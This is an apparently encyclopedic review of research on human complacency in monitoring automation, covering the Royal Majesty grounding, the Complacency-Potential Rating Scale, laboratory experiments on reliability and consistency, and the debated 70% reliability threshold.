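# Complacent Monitoring of Automation: Prior Attitudes, System Reliability, and When Attitudes Matter

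## What complacent monitoring is and how it is measured

Complacent monitoring, or complacency, means checking an automated system less often or less attentively than the situation warrants, so that its failures may go unnoticed. It can arise wherever a machine does the work and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, as on a flight deck or a ship's bridge. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, disagree about what causes it. Some trace it to attitudes people hold before they use the system, and others to how the system has performed. Still others argue that watching a reliable system less is often sensible.

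### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers thought the ship was 17 miles from there. No one was injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

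About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. It flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the flag, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west of its planned route. According to the NTSB, the crew did not notice the problem for more than 34 hours.

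The officers had many chances to notice that the GPS position was wrong. The receiver's screen showed "DR" and "SOL", for dead reckoning and for the loss of a satellite solution, and the officers knew what both meant. Every hour the officer on watch plotted coordinates from that same receiver on a chart, so he was checking the GPS against itself. A second, independent radio receiver gave the correct position where the ship grounded, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the way. The chief officer took a radar target for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer relieved him at eight o'clock. Shortly after half past eight the lookouts reported high red lights to port, and the second officer acknowledged the report but took no action. He never found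 the next buoy but told the master that he had. He testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When a lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again acknowledged the report but took no action.

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system first among the probable causes, followed by inadequate training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act. The investigators suggested that the officers may have believed three and a half years of dependable GPS made a second source of position unnecessary. This explanation fits the chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship, better than the second officer, who had joined the company on May 1 and had stood watches alone for under three weeks. The second officer had not spent years watching that unit work, so he may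 have already trusted electronics when he joined the ship, or picked up his colleagues' habits.

The officers had some reason to think that a GPS failure would come with a warning. The GPS had lost its signal before, and the crew could usually tell because the radar map moved erratically and an alarm sounded. The alarm went off when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

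The crew may have stopped checking because of their attitudes toward automation or because the system had a good record. The voyage can't show which, because nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand and there was no comparison crew whose equipment had a worse record. Separating the two explanations requires experiments, which need a definition of complacent monitoring.

### From incident code to working definition

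The term "complacency" entered research from aviation safety reporting. In a 1976 coding manual for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US collection of incident reports, Charles Billings and colleagues defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981, Earl Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He had noticed how often the word appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and proposed that researchers start studying it to develop countermeasures. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) recounts this history and adds that, two decades later, there was still little consensus on what complacency is or how best to measure it.

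Both early definitions describe a state of mind, which an investigator can only infer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives a working definition with three parts that an observer can record: a human is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and the performance of the whole system suffers as a result.

The second part of the definition is the hardest to apply because the researcher must say how much monitoring would have been enough. The usual standard is a normative monitoring rate, which is how often an ideal operator would check given the failure rate and the costs. The third part makes complacency easier to detect, but it also makes the same behaviour count as complacent or not depending on the outcome. If the Royal Majesty's officers had skipped the same cross-checks on an earlier voyage, when the antenna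 cable was intact, nothing would have gone wrong and they would not have met the definition. It therefore seems better to count insufficient checking as complacent whether or not a failure exposes it.

### The laboratory task

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory failed. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people perform a simulated air traffic control task. Some had an automated aid that gave advice on avoiding collisions and failed twice in a two-hour session. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh thought the attempt failed because the session was rather short and the participants had only one thing to watch. The pilots in the incident reports had usually been doing several jobs at once.

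The standard set-up therefore keeps participants busy with manual jobs that compete for their attention. It uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that simulates simplified flight-deck work. Participants hold a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick and keep fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. Meanwhile, automation monitors the engine gauges and corrects faults. Occasionally it misses a fault, and the participant is supposed to notice and respond. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency occurs under this kind of multi-task load, in both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

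The basic score is the detection rate, the share of automation failures that the participant catches. This score ignores false alarms, so someone who pressed the key continually would get a perfect score. Prinzel instead used an index called A′, which takes false alarms into account, and also recorded tracking error and perceived workload.

The experimenter controls how well the automation performs, and can vary two properties that are easily confused:

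- **Reliability level** is the share of cases the automation handles correctly. In the experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, the high level was 87.5%, or 14 engine faults corrected out of every 16, and the low level was 56.25%, or 9 out of 16.
- **Consistency** is whether that share stays constant. For some of their participants it did, at one level or the other, and for the rest it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

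Automation that consistently misses seven of every sixteen faults is unreliable but perfectly consistent. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), list reliability and consistency as separate factors that affect monitoring. Outside the laboratory the two tend to occur together, because the reliability of equipment that works nearly all the time varies little. Researchers can therefore seldom distinguish them using accident reports.

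Results from this task are limited by how few failures highly reliable automation gives participants to catch. At the 87.5% level, the automation fails on only two of sixteen faults, so each failure weighs heavily in the score. Even 87.5% reliability is poor for working equipment. A navigator whose GPS failed on every eighth reading would have frequent reminders to keep checking it.

### Attitude, trust and reliance

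Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguish what people think of machines from what they do with them. They use a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, as far as circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or other agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the task or accepting its output.

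Trust in this sense is directed at a particular system. An attitude toward automation is a person's general view of automated systems, held before using the one in question, and propensity to trust is a stable tendency to trust machines in general. A newcomer to a ship's bridge can have a high opinion of computers and no opinion of the ship's autopilot. After a month of use, the newcomer's trust in the autopilot may differ from their general attitude, and the dispute over the causes of complacency is partly about which of the two then determines how often they check it.

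Trust also does not determine behaviour by itself. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automated system and still not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Likewise, an officer who distrusts the GPS may skip the cross-check on a busy watch, and one who trusts it completely may do the cross-check because the master insists. Operators can also rely on a system and still monitor it well. The Royal Majesty's officers could have let the autopilot steer all the way to Boston while comparing its position with the second receiver every hour.

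Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Three related terms describe inappropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Automation bias occurs when people using an imperfect decision aid follow its wrong advice, or fail to act because it didn't prompt them. Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

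### Three measures that need not agree

Researchers have measured complacency in three ways. The most common is to count the automation failures that people miss. A more direct way is to record how people check the automation, either by tracking where they look or by hiding the underlying data behind a button and logging how often they press it. The third is to use a questionnaire, such as the 1993 Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (CPRS), which is about attitudes toward everyday automation. The CPRS measures complacency potential, a person's tendency toward complacent monitoring, rather than their actual behavior.

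The Royal Majesty case shows how far the first two measures can diverge. All the officers missed the failure, so their detection rate was zero. Yet they consulted the GPS receiver every hour, so they would have scored well on how often they checked it. The NTSB concluded that they apparently read the coordinates without attending to the letters on the same small screen. Conversely, a person who hardly ever checks may happen to look at the right moment and have a perfect detection rate. Whether people miss a failure also depends on how noticeable it is. The warning sound on the ship's receiver lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch.

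A questionnaire is an even less direct measure of the behaviour, because someone may express great confidence in machines and still check them diligently out of professional habit. If questionnaire scores and detection rates are unrelated, attitudes may not matter, the questionnaire may be poor, or the detection rate may reflect something other than how much people checked.

### The objection that complacency is a folk label

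Some critics object to the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel took automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion used as a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into specific things to measure, that they cannot be falsified, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed putting less weight on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of human performance.

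Suppose someone says that the officers missed the warning because they were complacent. If the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the warning, the explanation is circular. According to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, replacing the term "human error" with "complacency" still explains nothing.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended three related concepts against the charge that they are unfalsifiable: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that a large body of experiments supports them.

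The dispute continues. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, describe the 2004 critique as "thoroughly debunked" by the reply by Parasuraman and colleagues. This is too strong for complacency, which was the critics' leading example but is not one of the three concepts that Parasuraman and colleagues set out to defend. Endsley and Sasangohar were defending situation awareness, and the figures they cite concern that concept. The figures come from a review by Endsley of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies using objective measures found that the measures predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

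Current research methods offer a better defense of complacency as a concept. Researchers count how often people check the automation and how many failures they miss, which is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for. A claim that people check less under certain conditions can then be shown to be false. The reasoning is circular only when someone infers a state of mind from the lapse it is supposed to explain. A questionnaire completed before the task avoids this problem because people are scored before they miss any failures, and the scores may turn out not to predict who misses them.

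## The case that complacency begins with a person's attitudes

People who supervise the same automated system can differ widely in how well they watch it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports that in the condition with the worst monitoring, up to half of the participants detected no failures in one block of the session. All the participants in that condition had the same gauges and equally reliable automation. According to the attitude account, part of the difference in their monitoring must therefore have come from differences between them that existed before the experiment.

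Luck could produce some of that difference. At 87.5% reliability, a ten-minute block contains only two automation failures. If every participant had the same 30% chance of catching each one, 49% would still miss both. Better evidence comes from people who keep relying on automation after it has begun to fail. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments in which Riley let participants hand a simple task, sorting characters into letters and numbers, to an automated aid. In a version with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

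### From attitude to lapse

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, describe how an attitude might lead to a missed failure. They distinguish complacency potential, which shows in attitudes such as overconfidence in automation, from complacent behaviour. They suggest that the attitude may lead to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, such as inexperience with the equipment, high workload, fatigue or poor communication among the crew.

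They illustrate the problem with a report from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Controllers had cleared an airliner to cross a point at 24,000 feet, and then asked for a higher cruise speed once it levelled off. The captain entered the new speed in the flight management computer, and the entry deleted the altitude restriction. He and the first officer did not notice because they each had a different page of the computer open, and neither page displayed the restriction. The aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain wrote that the crew had become moderately complacent because they were confident that the aircraft would meet any restriction they had programmed. The crew had presumably been just as confident on earlier flights, when nothing deleted a restriction.

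Distinguishing the potential for complacency from complacent behaviour makes the account more plausible but harder to refute. Someone who scores high on complacency potential but monitors well in a quiet session does not disprove it, because the other conditions for complacency were missing. If researchers could explain every failed prediction this way, the account would be untestable. It becomes testable when they state in advance the conditions under which the attitude should affect monitoring. High workload is the easiest of these to arrange in a laboratory, and the manual tasks in the standard set-up already create it.

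Singh and colleagues treat complacency potential as an acquired attitude rather than a fixed personality trait. To explain how people acquire it, they use psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment." A person first encounters a device with no reason to think critically about it and accepts a first impression. Similar encounters strengthen that impression, and the person does not reconsider it when its accuracy becomes important. Their example is a pilot who skips certain items on the takeoff checklist for years without harm. The habit has consequences only when one of the skipped items is faulty and another condition, such as a heavy workload, is also present.

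On this view, attitudes come from experience, so a machine's record still matters. But years of using other machines, such as cash machines and autopilots, should also affect how someone monitors a system they have never used. On the rival account, people should start out monitoring a new system in roughly the same way and differ only as they learn how it performs.

### A questionnaire about everyday machines

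To test this, researchers need to measure attitudes before people start the task. Asking people directly how complacent they are may not work, because those who do not know they are complacent cannot report it. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, picks out one definition from a survey of over 1,000 pilots, in which the complacent pilot "has lost his guard without knowing it". Researchers can instead ask people what they think of machines.

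Singh and colleagues began with 100 statements about the benefits and drawbacks of automation, drawing on incident reports, existing questionnaires about computers, and discussions with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports chose the 20 statements that seemed most relevant. Sixteen of these count toward the score, and the other four are fillers that help check whether people are answering conscientiously. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the scoring is reversed for statements unfavourable to automation. Totals therefore run from 16, for low complacency potential, to 80, for high.

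The team gave the questionnaire to 139 undergraduates at the Catholic University of America, whose average age was 20. Their mean score was 57.7, with a standard deviation of about 6. Since neutral answers throughout would give 48, the typical student was favourable to automation. The team then used factor analysis, a technique that groups statements people tend to answer alike, and found five factors:

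| Factor | Example of a statement | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| General automation | Cash machines save time compared with a bank teller | 19.1% |
| Confidence | Automatic landing and similar systems have made flying safer | 11.0% |
| Reliance | Cash machines protect accounts against misuse by dishonest people | 9.0% |
| Trust | Computerised transfers have made bank transactions safer | 7.6% |
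| Safety | Depositing money at a cash machine feels safer than with a teller | 6.5% |

Singh and colleagues regard the last four factors as components of complacency, separate from general attitudes toward automation. But the statements are less distinct than the factors' labels suggest. The examples for reliance, trust and safety are all about whether electronic banking is secure, and it is hard to see why agreeing with one shows reliance while agreeing with another shows trust.

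The team also reported that the questionnaire was reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores. When 44 of the students filled it in again three months later, their two scores correlated at .87. Coefficient alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items go together and has a maximum of 1, was .90. That alpha is too high to be consistent with the factor analysis. For *k* items on a common scale, alpha can be no higher than *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/*λ*), where *λ* is the eigenvalue of the first factor, a measure of how much of the variance it explains. With 16 items and the published eigenvalue of 3.05, the limit is about .72. That would still meet the standard of .7 that the team cites for new measures. But a noisier score makes any real link with behaviour look weaker, which critics should allow for when the questionnaire predicts behaviour poorly.

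It is less clear that the questionnaire measures something that could make people careless. Someone who agrees that automatic landing has made flying safer may be well informed, but agreeing raises their score for complacency potential. Hardly any of the statements concern checking the automation. The closest is about worrying, when driving past a police speed trap, that the cruise control might not be working. A 2019 revision of the questionnaire added items on monitoring.

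Singh and colleagues also compared CPRS scores with scores on a questionnaire about using personal computers for planning and decisions, and found a correlation of only .05. They took this as evidence that the CPRS measures something distinct. But the attitude account depends on opinions about cash machines carrying over to an unfamiliar engine monitor, and here they did not carry over even to opinions about personal computers.

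The team acknowledged that most participants in this first study were young and had little work experience, that none were pilots, and that it had yet to show that scores predict performance.

### The first test against behaviour

Singh (1993) reported such a test later that year in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*. Twenty-four nonpilots performed the standard laboratory task and completed a personality test of extraversion, a checklist of how energetic they felt, and the CPRS. Whether the automation's reliability stayed constant or varied had a clear effect of its own on how many failures they caught.

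Among people with high CPRS scores, those with higher complacency potential tended to catch fewer automation failures. The correlation between score and detection rate was −.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in detection within that group. The researchers reported this correlation only for the high scorers. It may be that complacency potential affects monitoring only above some threshold. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring, as one would expect if complacency potential is an attitude rather than part of general temperament. However, in a sample of 24, a correlation has to exceed about .40 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

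The same problem affects the main result. If the researchers divided the group at the median score, only 12 people were high scorers. Fisher's transformation, ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], converts the correlation of −.42 to −0.448, with a standard error of 1/√(12 − 3), or one third. The 95% interval runs from −1.10 to 0.21 on the transformed scale, or from about −.80 to +.20 as a correlation. The data are therefore compatible with a very strong negative relationship, no relationship, or a weak positive one.

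The evidence for a threshold is weaker still, because it depends on a difference between the correlations in two groups of 12. Even if the correlation among low scorers was exactly zero, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. A study would need about 42 high scorers, and so about 84 participants, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −.42. Singh described the relationship as "modest", but this sample is too small to establish a relationship of that size.

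### Boredom and absent-mindedness

Eight years later, Prinzel, DeVries, Freeman and Mikulka ran a larger test, reported in *Examination of automation-induced complacency and individual difference variates* (2001). According to Gawron's summary, 40 undergraduates completed two 40-minute sessions of the same kind of task, a day apart. The researchers split the students at the median into groups with high and low complacency potential. They also measured how easily the students became bored and how absent-minded they were, the latter with questions such as whether they fail to notice signposts.

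The main result is the best evidence for the attitude account among these early studies. Prinzel reports that students with high complacency potential monitored significantly worse than everyone else when the automation's reliability was constant, but about as well as the low scorers when it varied. One would expect this pattern if an attitude leads to complacent behaviour only in suitable circumstances, and it suggests that attitude and system performance together affect monitoring.

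The other results make it doubtful that high scorers neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation. That trust should have left them more attention for the joystick, but their tracking error was almost twice that of the low scorers, 30.15 against 15.98. They also rated their workload higher, at 57 against 47 on a 100-point scale. They seem to have found the whole session harder. By contrast, students whose automation was constant tracked better than those whose automation varied, with errors of 17.20 and 28.94, as would be expected if they had shifted attention toward the manual task.

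Students who scored high for complacency potential may have missed failures because they also tended to be absent-minded. Gawron gives the correlations among the three questionnaire scores as .709 between complacency potential and absent-mindedness, .596 between complacency potential and boredom proneness, and .717 between boredom proneness and absent-mindedness. These figures imply that the correlation between complacency potential and boredom proneness falls to .18 when absent-mindedness is held constant, while the correlation between complacency potential and absent-mindedness falls only to .50 when boredom proneness is held constant.

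Prinzel, who led the study, writes that boredom proneness correlated with both complacency potential and task performance, and that absent-mindedness helped identify the people who would become complacent. His explanation starts from earlier research in which absent-minded people did as well as others on monitoring tasks but found them more demanding. He suggests that when several tasks compete for attention, such people run short of mental resources and may fall back on trusting the automation. If so, trust is a way of coping with overload, and changing someone's opinion of machines might not improve their monitoring.

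Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had concluded that boredom and complacency are separate, because participants whose only task was monitoring caught nearly every failure. Prinzel replied that they had not measured boredom, and that monitoring can be both tedious and demanding. *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* provides some support for his view. In it, Bhana surveyed 273 airline pilots and found that those more prone to boredom reported more complacent practices. But the pilots described themselves on both measures, so some may have been more willing than others to admit to faults of any kind.

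The researchers also disagree with Singh and colleagues about what kind of characteristic Singh's team was measuring. *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001), a thesis on the same three characteristics, concluded that "personality predispositions" influence who becomes complacent. The disagreement matters because an employer might change an attitude through training or experience, but would have to deal with a stable trait mainly by choosing different people or designing the work around them. The three-month retest does not settle the question, since the students' attitudes may have stayed the same only because nothing happened to change them.

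### Confidence in oneself

People also come to a task with an expectation about whether they can accomplish it, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called self-efficacy. Prinzel predicted that people who doubted their own ability to monitor would rely on the automation and become complacent. He recruited 30 people, most of them student pilots, and divided them at the median score on a questionnaire about how well they expected to do on a monitoring task. The two groups differed in confidence but had performed equally well on such a task.

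A week later, the participants began four 30-minute sessions with the usual three tasks. The confident group monitored better, with an average A′ of .89 against .74 for the less confident group, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As in the 2001 study, only one combination did significantly worse than the others: people with low self-efficacy whose automation had constant reliability. Because the groups were equally skilled beforehand, this is better evidence than the 2001 study that people's beliefs can affect how they monitor.

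Confidence was a disadvantage when the workload rose. Participants could hand the tracking task over to automation, and 87% of the less confident group did so, compared with none of the confident group. The less confident group then found the session less demanding and monitored better. Prinzel called self-efficacy a "double-edged sword". Handing over one task had freed people to watch the automation of another more closely, so low self-confidence is not simply a risk factor for complacency.

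The study gives the attitude account only indirect support, because it measured people's views of themselves, not of automation. The reported effect is also suspiciously large. The test statistic for the overall difference in monitoring, *F*(1, 28) = 247.82, implies that the two groups were between five and six standard deviations apart. Groups that far apart would hardly overlap, which is difficult to believe of people who had performed equally well on a monitoring test a week before, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

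## The case that complacency is a response to how the system performs

On the rival account, the machine's behaviour is the main cause of complacency, and almost anyone with other work to do will stop checking if its performance stays steady. In both of Prinzel's experiments, the people who monitored significantly worse than the rest had automation whose reliability stayed constant.

### Constant and variable reliability

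The central evidence is the experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Forty people took part in its two versions, in four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main version, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

The participants did the standard laboratory task, with automation monitoring four engine gauges. When a pointer moved off centre, the automation normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault corrected itself. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults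 it missed.

People whose automation switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught 82% of its failures, while those whose automation stayed at one level caught 33%.

Detection did not differ significantly between the two conditions during the first ten minutes, when they were identical because no switch had yet taken place. It differed in every ten-minute block after that. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* puts the onset at about 20 minutes, by which time the variable group had experienced only one switch.

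The researchers could rule out several other explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they did the whole job by hand, and neither traded accuracy for speed. Nor did the variable group watch the gauges at the expense of its other work, since tracking and fuel management were no worse. (Prinzel's students, by contrast, did track worse when the automation varied.)

By a rough calculation, people and automation together would have corrected more faults with the variable system than with the better of the two constant systems, even though the variable system was less reliable on its own. The variable system corrected an average of 11.5 faults out of 16, and people catching 82% of the rest would bring the total to about 15.2. The better constant system corrected 14, and people catching 33% of the rest would bring the total to only 14.7.

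The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People in the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group, even though they now had to find every fault themselves. Their continued inattention looks more like a habit than a response to a running estimate of how well the machine was performing.

None of this happened when monitoring was the only task. Constant reliability is therefore not enough to produce complacency. Both the system account and the attitude account apply only when operators have other tasks at the same time.

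### Consistency or level?

Complacency in this experiment depended on whether the automation's reliability changed. Participants whose automation consistently corrected 14 of 16 faults did not differ significantly from those whose automation consistently corrected only 9, a result Parasuraman and colleagues called somewhat surprising. The experiment therefore does not show that highly reliable automation makes its users complacent, though people often cite it as proof of that.

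Practice also cannot explain why the variable group did well. People generally find it easier to spot events that happen often, so if frequency were the explanation, the group with constantly poor automation should have done best. It had 7 failures to catch per block, while the variable group had an average of 4.5.

Still, the experiment was a weak test of whether the level of reliability matters. If the researchers divided their participants equally, each constant-reliability subgroup had six people. With groups that small, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. They could easily have missed a moderate effect.

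Other experiments do find an effect of reliability. May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that the detection rate fell as reliability rose. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to the conditions of real equipment by having the automation fail only once. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) cites that study and a later one by Bailey and Scerbo, which used reliabilities up to 99.7%, as evidence that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly. Testing with a single failure is realistic but gives a coarse measure, because each participant either catches the failure or misses it.

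The largest of these comparisons is weaker evidence that the level of reliability matters than its conclusion suggests. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, gave 120 students automation that corrected a constant 25%, 50% or 87.5% of faults. The students caught 59%, 46% and 42% of the automation's failures. The overall effect was significant, but most of it came from the difference between 25% and 50% reliability. Between 50% and 87.5%, roughly the range of the 1993 experiment, detection fell by only about three points, so the two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions do.

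Even with the worst automation, which missed three out of every four faults, the students overlooked about 40% of the faults it missed. The researchers had admitted only students who caught at least 60% of faults in a practice session without automation.

Half of these students had spent 30 minutes with the automation before the test and half had spent an hour. If complacency builds steadily with exposure, the second group should have monitored worse, but the two groups' detection rates were within a percentage point of each other. Either complacency develops fully within the first half hour, which would fit the rapid onset found in 1993, or exposure matters less than it would under this account.

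Onnasch and colleagues studied the question by recording where 65 engineering students looked while doing the same three tasks. Thirteen worked without help, and the rest had an alarm that announced most of the faults but left the student to find the gauge and reset it. The students were told that the alarm was imperfect but not how imperfect. The first three columns below give the study's design and results. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that students dealt correctly with every fault the alarm announced.

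| Alarm reliability | Unannounced faults per 16 | Faults caught by person and alarm together | Implied share of unannounced faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 16 | 73.2% | 73% |
| 68.75% | 5 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 4 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 95.8% | 33% |

The apparent effect of level in the last column is fragile. If students mishandled just 2% of the announced faults, the four alarm groups would all lie between 60% and 76%, with no steady decline. The differences in joint performance between those groups were also not significant.

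The eye movements are better evidence. Students with either of the two most reliable alarms looked relatively little at the gauges throughout the half hour. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at them more and more as time went on, much like students without an alarm. This increase appeared only while the alarm was silent, which is when a person who doubts it has reason to look. People evidently do learn how reliable a system is and adjust their attention to match, at least when it fails often enough for them to notice.

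Onnasch and colleagues and Singh, Tiwari and Singh both misread the 1993 experiment when they list it among those in which people adjusted to the level of reliability. Its large effect came from the consistency of reliability. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman found that effect again in 2000, and it also appeared in the experiments on individual differences. The evidence that people adjust to the level comes from other studies, and it is clearer in measures of where people look than in how many failures they catch.

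Nearly all equipment outside the laboratory belongs in the constant condition, so the consistency effect may explain why lapses are common on ships' bridges and flight decks, but not why one crew lapses and another with the same equipment does not.

### What a steady record does to the person watching

Parasuraman and colleagues predicted the consistency effect from Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, which Singh's team also used to explain how people acquire complacent attitudes. Langer thought these commitments form under routine, repetition and extremes of workload, all of which occur in an automated cockpit. People should therefore form a fixed view of automation early if it always behaves the same way, but stay open to revising their view if its behavior keeps changing.

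A premature commitment is itself an attitude, but it has a different source from the attitudes in the previous account. Singh's team had in mind attitudes formed over years of experience with machines such as cash machines and autopilots. Here the attitude forms within about 20 minutes of first using a particular system, and the experimenter controls whether it forms. It is closer to trust in that system than to a general opinion of machines, and a questionnaire completed beforehand could not measure it.

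For this idea to work, participants must have committed to the view that the automation could be left alone. That is easy to understand when a system corrects 14 faults in 16, but much harder when it corrects only 9. The design of the task may explain why they reached this view even with the less reliable system. A failure that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds, with no alarm or on-screen penalty. Participants who had stopped looking at the gauges saw only red warnings coming on and going off as the automation corrected faults, so poor automation would have looked much the same to them as good automation.

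That can't be the whole explanation, because unnoticed failures disappeared in the variable condition too. But when reliability switched, the number of red warnings in ten minutes fell from 14 to 9 or rose from 9 to 14, a change that even an inattentive person could see. The researchers did not test whether people noticed this change, and they did not measure the participants' commitments. They inferred the commitments from the detection rates that the commitments were supposed to explain, which is the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized.

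The results can be explained without reference to attitudes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of the operator as a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. Such a network has no prior opinion or first impression of machines, but it can learn not to respond to a moving pointer if the automation handles one fault after another.

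The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the advantage of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing the automated task back to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had found that last benefit in people, whether the handover was timed by a model or by the operator's own performance. According to the learning explanation, a period of manual work would re-establish the link between a moving pointer and a key press.

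The simulation shows that these effects can occur without attitudes, but not that people lapse in the same way, and its makers already knew the four findings it had to match. A stronger test would use a prediction on which the two explanations differ. For instance, if the lapse is a learned failure to respond, telling people truthfully that the automation is poor should help less than making them do the task by hand for ten minutes. If the lapse is a commitment, telling them might be enough.

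### Professionals

Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts too. In Prinzel's study of self-efficacy, most participants were student pilots, and monitoring was worst when the automation's reliability was constant.

If complacency is a response to how the system performs, professional experience may even increase it, because professionals mostly see their equipment work. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty, for example, had about two and a half years of experience with dependable GPS. The experiments show that experienced pilots can still become complacent, but they can't show how often professionals lapse at work, because a pilot in a laboratory is using an unfamiliar simulation and can miss a fault without consequences.

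### The 70% estimate

If people respond to how well a system performs, they should stop relying on one that performs badly. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find how unreliable a system must be before people ought to stop. They gathered experiments in which some people had an imperfect aid and others had only the raw data, and compared the two groups' performance at different levels of reliability. The benefit of the aid disappeared at about 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 75%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it.

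This figure has become something of a rule of thumb, but it is less certain than its narrow interval implies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. Their estimate was similar, at 65%, but their interval ran from 39% to 72%, so on these data an aid that is right half the time might help or hurt.

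Rein and colleagues also had trouble defining "percent correct" when they wanted to judge the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are going to pass too close together. Most pairs of aircraft are in no danger, and each time the software correctly gives no warning about one, that can be counted as a correct answer. The software scored above their interval when they counted a large set of these cases, and below it when they counted none. A 70% threshold therefore means little until someone has decided which of these easy cases count.

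Later experiments do not show a sharp break at 70% either. In the study by Onnasch and colleagues, students and a 68.75% reliable alarm together caught 91% of faults, while students with no alarm caught 73%. This hurt the first group's tracking, which began as the best of any group and deteriorated while the others' improved, but by the last ten minutes it was about level with that of the students with no alarm. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's judgments, and that one that was 60% reliable did not. Participants also relied too little on the good aids, so reliable automation does not always lead to overreliance.

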